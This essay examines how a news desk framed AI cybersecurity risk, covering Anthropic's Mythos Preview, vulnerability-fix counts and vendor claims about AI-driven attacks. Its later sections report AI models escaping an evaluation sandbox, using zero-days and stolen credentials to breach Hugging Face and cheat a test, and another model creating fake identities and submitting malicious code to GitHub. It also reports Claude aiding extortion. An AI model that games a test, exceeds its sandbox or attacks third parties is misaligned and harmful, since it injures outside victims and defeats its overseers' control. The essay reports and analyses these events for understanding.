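Almost every hacking story here began with a company that sells defenses or models. CrowdStrike cites AI-run attacks to promote its own AI analyst, which *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire* describes as able to work "at the speed and scale required". In an interview with SiliconANGLE, Meyers described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. That count doesn't measure damage, though a rate of about 19 commands a minute sounds alarming and makes a good argument for buying an automated defense.

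Anthropic's August 2025 report was more mixed as publicity, because it disclosed that Claude had helped to extort 17 organizations before anyone stopped it.

Outsiders can sometimes examine the evidence directly. In June 2026 the owner of a hijacked server contacted OALABS, a malware research group, which obtained the attacker's full prompt history. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes the attacker as an amateur who gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex vague, misspelled instructions. The attacker still got data from at least 14 companies, but failed to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency. OALABS could identify the attacker because they had asked the same agent to edit a résumé. The case supports CrowdStrike's claim about low-skilled attackers better than any growth rate does, because the prompt history shows how little the attacker knew and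 what the agent did in response.

A second security company's findings also add support, though less, because rivals share the same incentive. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, a Palo Alto Networks study, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) also tracked attackers whose agents broke into several kinds of system with standard tools. This is consistent with Meyers's point that the methods weren't new.

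On October 29, 2026, CrowdStrike reported that a group linked to China had used AI agents and a DeepSeek model to target more than 200 organizations, and had broken into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) pointed out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the first news story about it cited confirmation from a government or a victim. Either ministry could confirm or deny the break-in, and its statement would settle more than another vendor's could.

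## How does the desk frame AI security risk, and has the framing held up?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Three days later, Wired ran a story headlined "Anthropic's Mythos Will Force a Cybersecurity Reckoning—Just Not the One You Think". Many outlets covered the announcement that week and disagreed about what it meant, and there is now some evidence about which of them interpreted it best.

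### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) presented Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, as proof that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all the zero-days without human steering.

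Anthropic gave three examples, all patched by then. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which kept the flaw secret but would let the company prove later that it had known about it. Outsiders could therefore check only a few of the thousands of finds right away.

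Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. CrowdStrike, the source of the desk's October story about four hacking groups, was one of the launch partners.

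### A reckoning for developers

Two independent summaries describe Wired's argument similarly. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is a Security Wake-Up Call for Developers* says the more urgent problem was the developers who had spent a decade writing vulnerable code and "treating security as someone else's job", rather than the attackers who might get hold of Mythos. The AI Report's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Raises Cybersecurity Concerns for Developers* says the experts in the story saw a reckoning for such developers more than a direct hacking threat. Both summaries give little detail, and neither shows how much room the story gave to other views, but they fit its headline.

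The headline also looks like a reply to other coverage. On April 7, the New York Times had run a headline that quoted the word "reckoning" as Anthropic's claim.

The desk has not consistently used this story's framing. Newman's April 7 headline, "Anthropic Teams Up With Its Rivals to Keep AI From Hacking Everything", was much more alarming. Two weeks later, another Newman headline simply reported that Mozilla had used Mythos to find and fix 271 bugs in its Firefox browser.

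The best argument for Wired's frame is that Mythos created none of the flaws it found. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* made the same point, calling the model's findings an audit of "what was always broken". Keeping one model private doesn't remove the flaws, and someone else can find them with another tool.

But Anthropic's own examples fit this framing badly, because carelessness can't fully explain them. OpenBSD's developers are known for their care but still missed a flaw, and the FFmpeg flaw had survived millions of automated tests.

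David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, offered a stronger version of the framing. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, that companies already find more flaws than they repair: "We actually have a pile of them that we just don't fix." Lindner noted that over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. That figure meant little in April, because most of them had been found only weeks earlier, but later counts could test his claim.

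### A historic danger, or a product launch

Other coverage treated Mythos as a historic new danger. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* makes the best case for this view. Its writer disclosed having a fiancé at Anthropic and so sought outside opinions. The model's hacking skill had come from general improvements that every leading laboratory was pursuing, not from special training, so other models would soon have it too. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, estimated that openly downloadable models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware gang could find and use new flaws at little cost. Stamos also described a hopeful possibility, in which the number of flaws is huge but finite and defenders can fix them all.

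Skeptics thought Anthropic was presenting a product launch as a warning. The Ringer recalled that in 2019, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was at OpenAI, that company called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released it months later. Anthropic was also about to raise money at a valuation it hoped would reach $900 billion, and a stock market listing was to follow. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wondered whether the company lacked the computing power for a general release. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argued for discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone can verify them.

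The skeptics had some technical support. The security firm AISLE found that small, open models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had featured. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, pointed out that AISLE gave those models the pieces of code it already knew contained the bugs. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that much of the difficulty is locating a weak point among millions of lines. AISLE's test therefore shows that Mythos is not the only model that can recognize these bugs, but it does not show that a small model could have found them unaided.

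The Ringer conceded that Mozilla's 271 bugs looked real and that Mozilla had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. Most of the bugs seemed to be low priority, though at least three were rated high. A company with a commercial motive can still have a capable model, and several writers took a middle position. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* called Mythos "a real but incremental step". CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* expected Mythos to upend the way companies manage vulnerabilities, but doubted the larger claim that it would reshape cybersecurity.

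In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. This resembles what happened with GPT-2, although Anthropic had written in April that it wanted to release such models once it could block their most dangerous uses.

### Found, fixed and exploited

By June 2, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organizations. Repairs went much more slowly. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws, VulnCheck counted 217 marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software, so about 4% had been fixed.

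This supports Lindner's version of the frame more than Wired's. The obstacle was fixing the bugs, but the count can't show whether developers had been careless, because a volunteer swamped with reports and a company that ignores them produce the same backlog. Mozilla, which has paid staff and wanted the help, fixed its bugs quickly.

The count also doesn't show how dangerous the unfixed flaws are. The security researcher Patrick Garrity said in September that Mythos rated about 90% of the flaws it found as high severity, while maintainers put the share closer to 60%. If many of the flaws are minor, it makes sense to leave them for later, and the skeptics were right that "thousands" sounded worse than it was.

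Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, and that VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

The steady 1.4% is some evidence against a historic danger, because the flood of new flaws didn't make the average flaw more likely to be exploited. But 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400 flaws. If the share was similar in 2025, when the total was less than half as large, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled. That means more work for defenders, though it is far from the collapse envisioned in some coverage.

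The figure doesn't show who found the exploited flaws, whether AI helped exploit them, or how much damage followed. One flaw in a hospital's network may matter more than a hundred in obscure programs. Attackers have also had less time to use the most recently recorded flaws, so the share for 2026 could still rise.

The six months in Stamos's forecast ended in October. CrowdStrike's four groups used no new exploits, but they attacked between May and August, before that period ended, so their attacks are only weak evidence against the forecast.

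### Who does the hacking

In all three frames, a person directs the attack. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, instead distinguishes people hacking AI systems, people using AI to hack other systems, and AI systems hacking on their own without malice. He thinks attacks on AI systems matter least, and that unprompted hacking could be the most destabilizing because it may go unnoticed.

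The reasoning starts from the shared context that people leave unstated when they give instructions. Someone asked to fetch a coffee doesn't need to be told not to snatch one from a stranger. An AI system may lack that context, so it can reach a goal in a way its designers never wanted, which is called reward hacking. In one of Schneier's examples, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backward because it had no sensors at the back.

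Most of the desk's stories with independent accounts concern people's actions rather than unprompted hacking by AI. Its coverage of prompt injection and jailbreaks is about people hacking AI systems, while its coverage of PromptLock and CrowdStrike's four groups is about people using AI to hack. The April story also belongs in the second category, since its "reckoning" depends on attackers getting hold of a capable model. The nudify services and deepfake scams fall outside these categories because they harm people without breaking into anything. Few stories in this set are about unprompted hacking, though Wired may have published others.

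### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI (2026) described the incident in a statement on July 21, with later updates. The company was running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. To measure the most they could do, it had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

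The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was Artifactory, a program for installing software packages. The models found a zero-day in Artifactory and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, so they used stolen credentials and more zero-days to get into its servers and took the solutions from a production database. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

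Hugging Face detected the intrusion and suspected an AI agent was responsible but didn't learn whose it was until the following week. OpenAI's July statement said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. OpenAI's later technical report showed that the company had not known of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

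Many headlines used the word "rogue" for the models, which OpenAI's statement doesn't. Newport's *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?* collects examples, including a wire story that referred to the *Terminator* films. In the Associated Press article *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that such language shifts blame away from OpenAI, whose staff had chosen to turn the safeguards off. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the incident showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in hacking by a language model.

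These two claims are compatible, because Cools was talking about responsibility and Shea-Blymyer about what the models could do without direction. OpenAI chose the goal, removed the safeguards and built the sandbox, so the breach was its responsibility even though nobody there chose the target. Cools went too far in saying the AI had "followed specific instructions", since OpenAI prompted it to carry out complex attacks within a test, not to break into another company.

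Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge described the behavior more exactly in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), saying that the models never abandoned their assigned goal and showed no sign of scheming against their users. They cheated on the test, which is reward hacking of the sort Schneier describes. "Rogue" is misleading if it suggests that the models had a goal of their own, but "following instructions" is misleading too.

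Independent accounts include little about how Wired's desk covered the breach, so the breach is a better test of the April frame than of the desk. The frame explains how the models got in. They used flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face and credentials that people had left exposed, and more secure software would have made the attack harder. But the frame can't explain why the attack happened, because no criminal or spy was behind it. Preventing the next case also depends on how AI companies contain and monitor their own tests, which has little to do with other developers' habits.

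The breach is better evidence for a new danger than anything in the April announcement, because the models used zero-days against a real company that confirmed the intrusion. The launch frame has held up worst, since a publicity stunt would hardly need a real victim and an outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the events. Suspicion of a stunt did resurface, in the title of a commentary that Willison (2026) linked to.

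It was not the only case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British government researchers had all disclosed that models had left their test environments to cheat. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes a later case involving a successor to the model in Wired's April headline. During a July evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. Developers who carefully review strangers' code have some protection against such submissions, but they had no say in whether the test could reach GitHub.
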